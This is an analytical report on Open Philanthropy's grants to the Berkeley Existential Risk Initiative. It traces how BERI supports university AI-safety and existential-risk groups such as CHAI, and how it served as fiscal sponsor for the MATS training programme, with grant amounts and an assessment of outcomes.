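# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative since 2017

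## How an outside charity supports a university research group

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small US charity that gives free operational help to university researchers who work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. It buys things and hires people for them, and helps with their events. Despite its name, it is independent of the University of California, Berkeley. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in February 2017 and at first directed it as a volunteer. Sawyer Bernath took over in 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. His biography at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Sawyer Bernath*, lists him as executive director from 2019 to 2024. Elizabeth Cooper, previously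 deputy director, now holds the post.

Open Philanthropy, one of BERI's main funders, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), a month before it began funding BERI. It recommends grants, and its donors, chiefly Good Ventures, provide the money. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

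BERI's first large collaboration was with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI studies how people can control advanced AI systems and align their behaviour with human values. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 to BERI, partly for the staff who run BERI and partly for contractors and part-time employees to assist CHAI.

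Open Philanthropy explained its reason for going through an outside charity in its grant notice, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017). It had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. It valued BERI insofar as BERI could provide those services to CHAI, and thought it plausible that other institutions would benefit later. The notice has no figures on how long hiring or purchasing takes at Berkeley, and the early case for the model rests on examples.

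BERI's 2017 proposal gave two examples of its help to CHAI, each with a testimonial from someone it had helped. CHAI had arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside normal working hours, when university staff were not available, so BERI hired an event coordinator. Gianna Kone, Russell's administrator, wrote that the coordinator "was able to be there when nobody else could be". BERI also helped with CHAI's website, which Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained. It lent CHAI a contract web developer, who usually dealt with requests the same day, while CHAI was hiring its own contractor through the university. This let Milli give more attention to AI research.

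In both cases CHAI lacked a person when it needed one, but no Berkeley rule stood in the way. A researcher had been handling the website. Other obstacles do come from university rules. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), listed payments to contractors abroad, monthly software subscriptions, purchases from a supplier that the university does not support, and hiring a research assistant for one month at two days' notice. He thought it unlikely that existential risk researchers' stranger projects cause them more of these problems than other academics have. If he was right, the difficulty is common across universities, and BERI focuses on one field more because of its mission than because researchers in that field have a special need.

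### From application to purchase

In 2017 researchers brought BERI a gap they had already identified and discussed whether BERI could fill it. The executive director, in consultation with advisers, vetted each task for its likely impact and its "replaceability", roughly whether someone else would do it if BERI did not. Later BERI turned to open calls. In an early one, it extended its free services beyond its first partners. By then it had provided a little over $1 million of support at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge.

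BERI's 2022 call was open to university-affiliated groups and individuals working on "longtermist" projects (those aimed at humanity's distant future). In 2023 it invited research groups and individual academics whose work fitted its mission. The university connection mattered in practice to one respondent to BERI's January 2022 survey, who had lost eligibility after leaving an organisation and regretted having to move operations elsewhere.

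Once BERI has accepted a group, its researchers can request help as needs arise. In both calls, BERI offered to buy equipment, software and food, provide an Uber account for travel, and hire experts for research support. The researchers pay nothing, because donors have already covered the cost. BERI buys the items itself and employs or contracts the experts, who work inside the research group and have no part in running BERI.

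In April 2026, for example, BERI was looking for a research assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics laboratory at Princeton, for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The initial term was six months, with an extension likely if the fundraising succeeded. Pay for the whole term would total about $9,000 to $13,000, a small sum to put through a university's recruitment process.

BERI's 2017 proposal also described a hiring method it called "try before we buy". BERI would first give a prospective employee or contractor a smaller project, typically for two months, and offer larger work only if the trial went well. It expected to try a few people for some roles before finding someone capable, reliable and communicative enough, and it budgeted for several trial periods per role. BERI thought a small charity could do this far more easily than a university-based research group.

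The method protects researchers from being stuck with a poor hire, but it leaves the contractor with the uncertainty, starting with two months of work and no promise of more. BERI recognised part of this problem. It told Open Philanthropy that it is hard to run an organisation that depends on people without being able to guarantee prospective contractors at least a year of funded work. The short trials therefore depended on a funder willing to commit for longer, and BERI asked for a year and a half.

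### Three ways to pay for the help

A funder that wants to help a university group can give money to the university, give BERI general support to spend on any of its work, or give BERI a grant earmarked for a specific group, programme or purpose.

Funders ordinarily pay the university directly, as Open Philanthropy did in March 2017 when it recommended $1,995,425 in general support to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, mainly to build reserves and make new hires (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Under a grant like this, the university employs the staff and applies its own purchasing checks, and the funder doesn't have to sustain a second organisation. But the centre then has to work at the university's pace. The institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that its closing statement referred to "increasing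 administrative headwinds" from the faculty that housed it, though this is the institute's own account. BERI had named the institute in 2017 as a group it expected to support. The closure shows a limit of BERI's model, because a charity can find a research centre a contractor within days but cannot replace the university as the centre's home.

General support pays for things that no single research group has much reason to fund, such as BERI's accounts and staff time for unforeseen requests. It also leaves the choice of groups to BERI, which deals with researchers every day. One of the earliest grants to BERI, made in March 2017 when it was a month old, was not tied to any research group. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled charitable fund, gave all the money it had, $14,838, towards the $50,000 Critch had requested. The grantmaker's reasons, given in Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017*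 (2017), were that a body outside any university could serve several organisations and act faster, that Critch could make it happen, and that after a year or two it would be possible to get a sense of how helpful BERI had been.

An earmarked grant lets the funder assess the research itself and leave the spending to BERI. Open Philanthropy later used this form for several research groups and for MATS, a training programme for new AI alignment researchers. It has also paired grants to BERI with direct grants to universities. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions, BERI received $713,000 in February 2024 for work on AI risk management frameworks and standards, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a Berkeley research centre, received a separate grant for related work. For a 2025 summer fellowship in Chicago,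 Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $380,800, one to the University of Chicago and one to BERI. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago* lists $245,000 for the university, which would leave about $136,000 for BERI.

Each earmarked project brings payroll, invoices and reports, but the grant may not pay for the core staff who handle them. A funder can include a share for core staff in the grant. Open Philanthropy also once recommended $70,000 for BERI's university collaboration programme as a whole, to enlarge its 2024 cohort. Otherwise the funder relies on other donors to support the core staff. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, BERI had received over $7 million from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Those totals overstate what was available for research support, since BERI also made grants to other organisations in its early years.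 Tallinn gave about $5 million to that grants programme in December 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

Using BERI costs money. In the 2017 budget, about two fifths of the money was for BERI's core operations. That is a high share, but BERI was new and intended the same staff to serve other groups too. Universities also commonly keep part of a grant for overheads, so the useful comparison is between the two charges and what each buys. BERI's help is worth its cost when a delay would cause serious problems, as with a workshop whose date is fixed, but it is much harder to justify for a purchase that the university would have made a week later.

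Oversight is a more serious worry. University rules on suppliers, hiring and foreign payments slow researchers down, but some of those rules exist to catch conflicts of interest or misuse of money. When BERI pays, it has to catch these problems itself. It has an annual audit, tax filings and a board of directors. Its 2026 advertisement for a deputy director listed intellectual property, conflict-of-interest policies and the legal classification of contractors among the matters the deputy would handle or learn. But very few people operate these controls, and their work is largely to help researchers get what they ask for. In an October 2024 recruitment post for BERI, Cooper listed being able to tell someone "yes, we can do that" among the pleasures of the job. A university purchasing office has less reason to please researchers, so it is slower but sometimes better at catching problems.

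### Growth and the people who run BERI

BERI has grown quickly. It had 14 university collaborations in January 2022, when it surveyed the people it helped. That July, Bernath put the number of research groups at 22 in an advertisement for a job at BERI. BERI (2024) reported 37 university groups early in 2024, and by April 2026 it had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries.

These counts may not measure the same thing. BERI uses "collaboration" to mean its arrangement to support a particular group or project, and the earlier figures cover university or research groups. By 2026 BERI was also offering fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own, and it described its clients as university research groups "and other projects". Part of the increase from 37 to 115 could therefore come from a wider definition.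 The reported funding also rose, but those figures may not be comparable either. BERI had provided a little over $6 million of support in total between 2017 and the summer of 2023, and then reported more than $8.26 million "in grants" for 2025 alone, which could mean money received or money paid out.

The core staff grew much more slowly. In July 2022 Bernath was looking for a deputy, who would be BERI's first core hire in three years. Cooper took the job in the spring of 2023, bringing the full-time core staff from one person to two. That year BERI took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year. By the published counts, BERI had 22 groups per full-time core staff member in mid-2022 and 18 or 19 in early 2024, so the second hire was roughly enough to keep pace with the growth up to then.

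By her own account, Cooper spent 35% of her time over twelve months as deputy on direct support of collaborations (calls, hiring rounds, payments, purchases), 23% on general management and 15% on finance. She spent the rest on writing, professional development and assorted tasks such as human resources and fundraising. About half of BERI's work was planned, and the other half was new requests from researchers, new ideas and jobs that had piled up. In one fortnight she logged 80 entries, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours.

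Work this fragmented is hard to hand over. Cooper had a background in finance and took on far more of the accounting than BERI had planned, so a successor without that background would leave some of that work uncovered. In several comments in the 2022 survey, respondents praise an individual contact at BERI, whose name was removed, for quick replies and good judgement. Researchers who value BERI for its speed rely largely on one or two people who know how their university works, and contractors will still need to be paid each month if those people leave.

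BERI plans to train a successor to its executive director. In 2026 it advertised for a deputy, at a salary of $110,000 to $150,000, who would be the director's "long-term successor" and able to run BERI alone within one to two years. BERI says the job covers what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation. Cooper herself rose from deputy to executive director, but her promotion exposed a weakness in the plan by leaving the deputy's post vacant. She was recruiting for it in October 2024, and BERI was recruiting for it again in April 2026. A deputy would protect BERI against the loss of its director only once trained, and would do less to reduce the workload. To help with the workload, BERI expected to make several more hires within twelve months. If they join the core staff, an earmarked grant will cover their cost only if the funder specifically includes it.

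## Paying for engineers, computing and interns at CHAI

Open Philanthropy's first grant to BERI, recommended in July 2017, included funding for BERI's core staff. The grant was $403,890, with $162,490 (about 40%) for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. BERI expected both sums to last eighteen months.

Besides Critch, BERI then had a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. Critch had a full-time research job and wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI, so he needed a part-time deputy, who might later replace him. The core money was for this deputy, a part-time operations manager to handle payroll, legal compliance and donations, and a contract writer to work on grant proposals, internal policies and the website. A charity needs most of this before it can pay its first contractor, and the cost is about the same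 for two contractors as for six.

The sum was modest, at about $108,000 a year for all of BERI's core operations. That is slightly less than the lowest salary BERI offered for a deputy director in 2026, though the 2017 posts were part-time or contract. BERI's own funds came to about $50,000, made up of $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan repayable within the year. They would have covered the core budget for five or six months and left nothing for contractors.

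In December 2017 BERI received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each, according to Timelines Wiki, which together exceeded its eighteen-month core budget. So Open Philanthropy's core funding was most valuable in BERI's first few months, when it had few other donors. By December BERI had also started making grants, so its running costs may have outgrown the July budget.

### The roles in the 2017 budget

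BERI proposed six contract roles at CHAI, roughly in this order of priority:

1. A machine learning engineer, to release CHAI's software as open source, reproduce published AI results in a form CHAI could use, and turn theoretical algorithms into working code.
2. A special projects contractor, for occasional tasks such as researching design firms or ergonomic desks.
3. An event coordinator in the San Francisco Bay Area, to find venues and handle registration and logistics.
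4. A typesetter, to format papers in LaTeX, the document system that computer scientists commonly use.
5. A Python developer, to resolve conflicts between software packages and review code.
6. An illustrator, for papers and presentations.

BERI argued for hiring engineers because of career incentives as well as slow university hiring. Young academics advance by publishing, so they gain little from spending months on software or on reproducing someone else's result. An engineer who wants to work in industry can gain a good deal from the same work, because employers there value finished products. If this is right, CHAI could not have met the need by taking on more doctoral students. But BERI had not yet shown that it could recruit or manage such an engineer.

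Spread evenly, the $241,400 would have come to about $40,000 per role over the eighteen months, which suggests part-time work or short contracts. BERI also intended to move money between roles as it learned which ones CHAI valued most. The list therefore indicates which roles BERI and CHAI thought useful in 2017, but BERI could have left some of them, such as the illustrator, unfilled and still kept to the terms of the grant.

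BERI had also asked for a possible further $245,810, which Open Philanthropy left out of this grant without giving a reason. The money would have paid for more work from many of the same contractors, some of it for CHAI and some for other researchers. In the longer run BERI hoped to offer almost any amenity that a company gives its staff, from travel booking to office snacks. The extra money would have raised the total to $649,700 and, since BERI's estimate for core operations stayed the same, lowered the core share from 40% to 25%. The 40% share was therefore high partly because this first grant was small.

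### Four more grants for CHAI

Open Philanthropy recommended four more grants to BERI for work with CHAI, and each had a narrower purpose than the first.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff, and contractors and part-time employees for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning research engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI, and two years of support for CHAI |
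| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster, other computing resources and a part-time system administrator |
| January 2024 | $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

The first four grants total $2,485,050, and all five total $3,535,050. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given BERI over $3.3 million by July 2022, so about three quarters of that money was for the work with CHAI. None of the four later grant notices mentions BERI's core staff.

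The January 2019 grant was for engineers, hired by BERI temporarily or permanently, who would work only on the CHAI collaboration. Engineers had been at the top of the 2017 list of roles. Open Philanthropy said that, after talking to various professors and students, it believed CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Those people were well placed to know where the research was stuck, but they would also receive the help free of charge and so had little reason to turn it down. Open Philanthropy published no figures on how much work was waiting for an engineer. The grant came eighteen months after the first one, when the original budget would have run out if BERI had spent it on schedule, so some of the $250,000 may have paid for existing help to continue.

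Open Philanthropy published a purpose for each of the next three grants but no reason for making them, so any explanation of why CHAI's needs changed is inferred from the purposes and dates.

In November 2019, ten months later, Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000, nearly three times as much. The simplest explanation is that CHAI had found the technical help useful and wanted to keep it. In January, Open Philanthropy had called the people BERI would hire "research engineers", but it now called them "researchers". Perhaps they had begun to do their own research, though the change may only be loose wording. The grant funded them for one year and supported CHAI for two. Open Philanthropy did not say how much was for each or describe the support for CHAI any further, so this is the hardest of the five grants to check against results.

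Open Philanthropy also gave the university $200,000 directly that month, as recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2019). CHAI planned to spend it on research by graduate students and postdocs. This division of labour looks sensible, because students and postdocs already fit into a university's pay system and depend on the university for their degrees or academic posts, while an engineer on a one-year contract needs much less from it.

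The February 2022 grant shifted the emphasis from staff to computing. Open Philanthropy wanted BERI to help create an "in-house" cluster, a group of linked computers for CHAI's own use. Owning a cluster tends to be cheaper than renting time on a cloud company's computers if a group uses it heavily for years, but the group has to maintain it, which is presumably why the grant included a part-time administrator.

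CHAI probably had enough users by then to justify a computing cluster. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted nine faculty investigators, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and many undergraduates and interns. By then, a shortage of computing probably limited their work more than a shortage of programming help. The cluster would also have continuing costs, since the administrator has to be paid every month and the hardware eventually has to be replaced. Open Philanthropy did not state how many years the $1,126,160 had to cover, or how much of it was for equipment.

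The January 2024 grant supported people who were new to CHAI. Open Philanthropy first announced $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing, and by May 2025 it had revised the total to $1,050,000, including the original $500,000. The increase could have paid for more interns, higher stipends, more computing or a longer period. CHAI already had interns in 2022, but the grant may have allowed it to run a larger internship. The grant also suited BERI, because interns who stay for a few months need a new set of payments every year.

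### The much larger grants to the university

BERI was never the main channel for Open Philanthropy's funding of CHAI. In August 2016, almost a year before the first BERI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to UC Berkeley to launch the centre. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), it said an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to learn about and work on the subject. The university's grant was nearly fourteen times the size of BERI's 2017 grant, but the gap was smaller per year, with about $1.1 million for the university and $270,000 for BERI.

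In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its direct support with a five-year grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021) now lists the grant at $11,955,246. Open Philanthropy expected the larger sum and the long commitment to let CHAI expand its research and student training. Including the $200,000 from 2019, the university received about $17.7 million in total. The five BERI grants bring the combined total to $21.2 million, of which they make up about a sixth.

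The renewal more than doubled Open Philanthropy's direct support for CHAI, to about $2.4 million a year, yet a year later Open Philanthropy sent another $1.1 million through BERI for a computing cluster. It may have thought BERI could buy and run the equipment more easily than the university could, which would be evidence for BERI's model. Or CHAI may have realized it needed a cluster only after planning how to spend the renewal, which would show only that CHAI needed more money.

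According to Russell, CHAI's researchers published 54 papers and six of its students completed doctorates in the eighteen months to the end of 2021. A funder can learn only a limited amount about the BERI grants from these totals, because most of Open Philanthropy's support for that work went straight to the university and CHAI had other donors. To find out what the BERI grants bought, a funder has to look for particular engineers, machines and interns.

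### Tracing the engineers

The best-documented help that BERI gave CHAI came from the event coordinator and the web developer, before any of these grants. That help was a reason to expect good results from the first grant, but it was not a result of it.

Two engineers at CHAI fit the description in the 2019 grants. According to Russell's 2022 report, research engineers Steven Wang and Cody Wild both left, Wang for a master's degree at ETH Zurich and Wild for Google Research. The report covers July 2020 to December 2021, and the November 2019 grant was due to last until late 2021.

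Both co-authored *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, a paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning conference. Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrations of a task. Wild also co-authored a paper on clusters within neural networks, and another, *Adversarial Policies*, on attacking systems trained by trial and error. *MIT Technology Review* covered *Adversarial Policies* in a feature. This work went beyond the supporting role BERI described in 2017, when it expected an engineer mainly to write and test code for other people's research.

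But Russell does not say who employed Wang or Wild. BERI may have hired them with Open Philanthropy's money, or the university may have paid them from its own grants. Wild went to Google, which matches BERI's prediction that the work would appeal to engineers interested in industry, and Wang went back to university, but neither move shows who had employed them.

Even a BERI contract would not show which donor had paid, because BERI had also received gifts from Tallinn and, by July 2022, over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk. In 2017, BERI planned to record its contractors' hours but to share the figures only with funders, in confidence. Open Philanthropy may therefore know exactly which engineers it paid for and how long they worked, even though this cannot be determined from CHAI's report.

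### Tracing the cluster and the interns

CHAI's next report covers May 2022 to May 2023, beginning three months after the cluster grant. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2023) listed 32 papers by student researchers, three new postdocs and two full-time hires (a senior scientist and a policy fellow). He did not mention a cluster or a system administrator. CHAI's researchers found a way to beat superhuman Go-playing programs that year, but Russell did not say whose computers they used.

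This is weak evidence that anything went wrong, since most of the report is about publications, talks and meetings with policymakers. Buying and installing the equipment could have taken more than a year, and an administrator employed by BERI might not appear among CHAI's hires. Still, the grant was worth nearly half a year's direct support from Open Philanthropy, and a working cluster of that value would have been an obvious thing to report to donors. It is unclear whether BERI completed the cluster and, if so, when CHAI began to use it.

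Ram Rachum, an AI researcher who had worked on his own for three years, joined CHAI as an intern in the spring of 2025. After a month in Berkeley, he described working alongside 20 other interns in *Research update* (2025). Each had a separate research direction, though many had teamed up. Rachum chose to work alone, studying how rates of cooperation rise and fall among his simulated agents, and presented his work at CHAI's weekly meeting.

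So CHAI had at least 21 interns at one time, within the two years that Open Philanthropy originally set for the grant. If the grant had paid for 21 interns in each of those years, the original $500,000 would work out to about $12,000 per intern and the revised amount to about $25,000, including software and computing. Either is plausible for a stay of several months, depending on how much computing each intern used. But Rachum does not mention who paid him or the others. Some may have had their own funding, so BERI may have paid fewer than 21.

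## Extending the support to other groups and to MATS

In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations. That would have paid for about seventeen months of core operations at the rate of the 2017 budget. In May 2020 BERI posted a call for new collaborators on the EA Forum, and it issued another call in each of the next three years.

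Open Philanthropy made a second general grant, of $100,000, in 2022 and did not tie it to new collaborations. Split evenly among the 22 groups BERI was helping that July, it would come to about $4,500 each. The $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 intake came in October 2023, three months after that year's call for applications, so it may have let BERI accept more of the people who had already applied.

These three grants total $320,000 over nearly four years. Tallinn gave more towards the same costs. On the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he gave BERI $247,000 in general support in the second funding round of 2020, $60,000 in the second round of 2023 and $126,000 in 2024. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for BERI's growth to 37 university groups by early 2024, but it was not BERI's largest donor.

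### Grants for particular groups

Of the research projects outside CHAI, the largest amount went to work on AI standards, including risk management frameworks, which set out how an organisation should identify and control the dangers of its AI systems. Open Philanthropy started with $300,000 in July 2021, then recommended another $210,000 in April 2022 and $713,000 in February 2024, for a total of $1,223,000.

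Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley much smaller companion grants of $20,000 in 2022, less than a tenth of what BERI received, and $200,000 in 2024. It did not explain why BERI received most of the money. The work may have needed staff whom BERI could hire more easily. In October 2022 Tony Barrett advertised for a research assistant in AI standards development, in a post that the EA Forum lists under BERI.

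Tallinn gave BERI's collaboration with the same centre $522,000 in early 2023, $141,000 in 2025 and $57,000 in 2026, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both funders may therefore have helped fund any frameworks that came out of the collaboration.

BERI received much less for individual professors' laboratories. The clearest case is the InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley, where Anca Dragan's group researches AI agents that can work with and around people. Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 to BERI for the laboratory and gave the university $775,000 in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. BERI received about 7% of the total.

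Two other grants were even smaller but lasted longer. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* lists $40,000 over three years, awarded in June 2022, for a project led by Samuel Bowman at New York University. Bowman planned to develop a dataset and methods for language model alignment research. Open Philanthropy also recommended $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which studies how people and AI systems interact, including how a system can learn what people value.

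These two grants come to about $13,000 and $10,000 a year. Either amount could pay for occasional help or software but could not support a laboratory.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at Oxford, received $35,000 through BERI for its research. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn gave the initiative $311,000 in 2025 through the university's own development fund.

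Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity work through BERI, recommending four grants totalling $451,571 over two years for BERI's collaboration with Kevin Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab. A further $100,000 followed in March 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Support for Kevin Esvelt's Research*. Esvelt's group received over three times the combined total of the Bowman, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Oxford Martin grants through BERI.

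### Oxford and Cambridge

Tallinn was the main backer of BERI's collaborations with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $478,000 of his money for BERI's work with the Oxford institute and $253,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of the institute. Jed McCaleb, another donor, added $17,000 for each. The Cambridge collaboration received $20,000 from Tallinn in 2020 and $37,000 in 2021. In the 2021 round he also gave the Cambridge centre $145,000 through Cambridge in America, a separate charity, so BERI handled about a fifth of that round's money for the centre.

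Open Philanthropy does not appear to have earmarked any BERI grant for either centre, though its general support for BERI may have helped them indirectly. It also funded the Oxford institute directly, and lists $3,121,861 for the institute's research scholars programmes in 2021 and a separate $400,000 for administrative and operational support. The second grant paid for much the same kind of help that BERI offers, so Open Philanthropy did not always choose BERI even for operations.

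### From Stanford fellowships to MATS

BERI's work for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) began with summer fellowships, which matched students with mentors who worked on reducing existential risk. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI for the fellows' stipends. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* records another $400,000 in June 2022.

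SERI could already receive donations through Stanford. In the second half of 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $125,000 from Tallinn and McCaleb for SERI, with Stanford University as the recipient. In the next round, it recommended $347,000 from the same two donors for a collaboration between SERI and BERI, and BERI received the money. Open Philanthropy used both routes. Besides the stipends, it lists direct grants to SERI of $1,500,000 for education about global catastrophic risks and $630,000 for general support.

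None of these donors published a reason for adding BERI. One plausible reason is that summer fellowships involve many small payments in a short time, and a university may find it awkward to pay people who are not its employees and sometimes not its students.

MATS grew out of the same partnership and needed the same support on a larger scale. It started as a two-month programme in which students researched AI alignment under a mentor. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 to BERI for the programme in November 2021. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor in the initial trial.

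SERI's organisers recruited the participants and designed the programme. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z invited applications for a second cohort with six mentors in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). Participants would spend four weeks on part-time reading and discussion, then two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. Those who did well would go to Berkeley for eight weeks of research. They would receive $6,000 for completing the first two stages and $16,000 at the end, and the programme would pay for their housing and offices.

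Kidd and the other organisers spent so much on logistics because they thought many capable people stayed out of alignment research for lack of contacts, colleagues or a secure income. They also thought that sharing houses and offices helped participants develop ideas, and said they had seen promising results from this in the first round. One commenter on the announcement worried that the two-week trial might deter undergraduates who could not afford to lose a summer placement, since they could be dropped halfway through.

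Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,008,127 to BERI for this second cohort in April 2022. At $22,000 for each participant who finished, the grants would have paid about 45 people, with nothing left for housing, offices or staff. Other donors also contributed, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists $316,000 for MATS in June 2022.

BERI supplied MATS's legal and financial structure. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was the programme's fiscal sponsor until 2024 and received grants on its behalf. It is less clear how much of the daily work, such as finding housing or arranging offices, BERI's core staff did. BERI had so few core staff that it must have left most of this work to the MATS organisers or to people hired for the programme.

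### Three organisations share the funding

From late 2022, Open Philanthropy divided its funding for MATS among BERI, AI Safety Support (a charity that helps people enter the field) and Conjecture, an AI company with an office in London.

| Date | What the money supported | BERI | AI Safety Support | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First round | $195,000 | – | – |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | $1,008,127 | – | – |
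| October 2022 | London extension of a cohort that began in Berkeley | – | – | $457,380 |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | – |
| April 2023 | London extension of the third cohort | – | – | $245,000 |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | – |
| November 2023 | MATS, including the winter 2023–24 programme | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | – |
| **Total** | | **$6,320,705** | **$3,511,471** | **$702,380** |

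The programme's growth accounts for much of the increase. It had six mentors when the second cohort was announced and 17 when applications opened for the third. The third cohort was also the first for which all three organisations received money, about $3.8 million in total.

Open Philanthropy said in October 2022 that Conjecture would provide office space and operations support in London. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* lists the second London grant, for an extension of the third cohort.

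It is harder to understand how BERI and AI Safety Support divided the costs. For the third cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to BERI and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support. It described the two grants in nearly the same words and did not state which costs each would cover. BERI's share of the combined funding was 57% for that cohort, fell to 26% for the fourth and rose to 78% in November 2023. If one organisation had always paid the participants and the other had always paid the staff, the shares would probably have been steadier.

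Open Philanthropy's internal budgets may have had some influence on the split. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy placed BERI's $428,942 under its work on risks from advanced AI and AI Safety Support's $1,240,840 under its work on building a community of people concerned with global catastrophes, so two of its teams may have shared the cost. But it put both grants for the third cohort under AI risk, so this cannot explain why the split began. Differences in where staff worked, or in which organisation could hire them, are equally possible explanations.

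BERI had taken on MATS as a service to SERI, a Stanford group, but two years later Open Philanthropy's grant notices no longer mentioned SERI or any other university partner. In its notice for the November 2023 grants to BERI, Open Philanthropy called MATS a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support. It also added interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) and governance to alignment as the programme's subjects.

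### MATS becomes independent

MATS Research became a separate charity, and its fiscal sponsorship by BERI ended before 2024, but BERI continued to transfer money to it after that. MATS lists a payment of $1,000 from BERI on 29 January 2024, presumably to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. BERI paid $500,000 in May, another $500,000 in June and $450,000 in March 2025, for a total of $1,950,000.

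The dates and amounts suggest that these payments passed on earlier grants for MATS and were not new support from BERI's own funds. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* dates the last grant to just before the separation, and much of the $2,641,368 was probably still unspent when MATS left. BERI may also have held money from other donors. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $442,000 of Tallinn's money to BERI for MATS and its London organisation. Adding BERI's transfers to the original grants would therefore risk counting the same money twice.

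Open Philanthropy continued to fund MATS through AI Safety Support for slightly longer. Its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants totalling $2,381,609 in May 2024. The next month, Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to MATS itself, through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which handles donations for many funders.

Direct funding then grew quickly. MATS lists about $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and about $20 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in 2025, more than three times what BERI received for MATS over two years. BERI had enabled MATS to accept large grants before MATS became a charity, but the programme did not need BERI to expand further.

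### MATS compared with CHAI

The five MATS grants to BERI total $6,320,705, almost 1.8 times the $3,535,050 for CHAI. Open Philanthropy awarded the MATS grants between November 2021 and November 2023, while the CHAI grants spanned six and a half years.

BERI was also a much more important channel for MATS than for CHAI. It received 60% of the $10.5 million for MATS in the table above, compared with about a sixth of Open Philanthropy's money for CHAI. CHAI could have continued without BERI, though perhaps with fewer engineers or slower purchases. Early MATS needed a charity to receive its grants, so if BERI had refused, Open Philanthropy would have had to find another, perhaps AI Safety Support.

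At CHAI, BERI proposed specific jobs and hired people to do them. MATS had its own organisers, who chose the mentors and designed the training, and much of its budget went to participants. The larger total for MATS therefore does not mean that BERI contributed more to it than to CHAI. If someone else runs the programme, a fiscal sponsor can process $2 million for one cohort with less work than it takes to find and manage a few good engineers.

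Open Philanthropy's known grants to BERI, including the Stanford fellowships and BERI's estimated share of the Chicago fellowship, come to about $12.9 million. MATS accounts for almost half. Only about $412,000, or 3%, was explicitly for BERI's core operations or general support. Some of the earmarked grants may have included a fee for BERI, as is common in fiscal sponsorship, but Open Philanthropy's notices do not list one. If BERI charged MATS a percentage, it lost a large source of income when the programme left.

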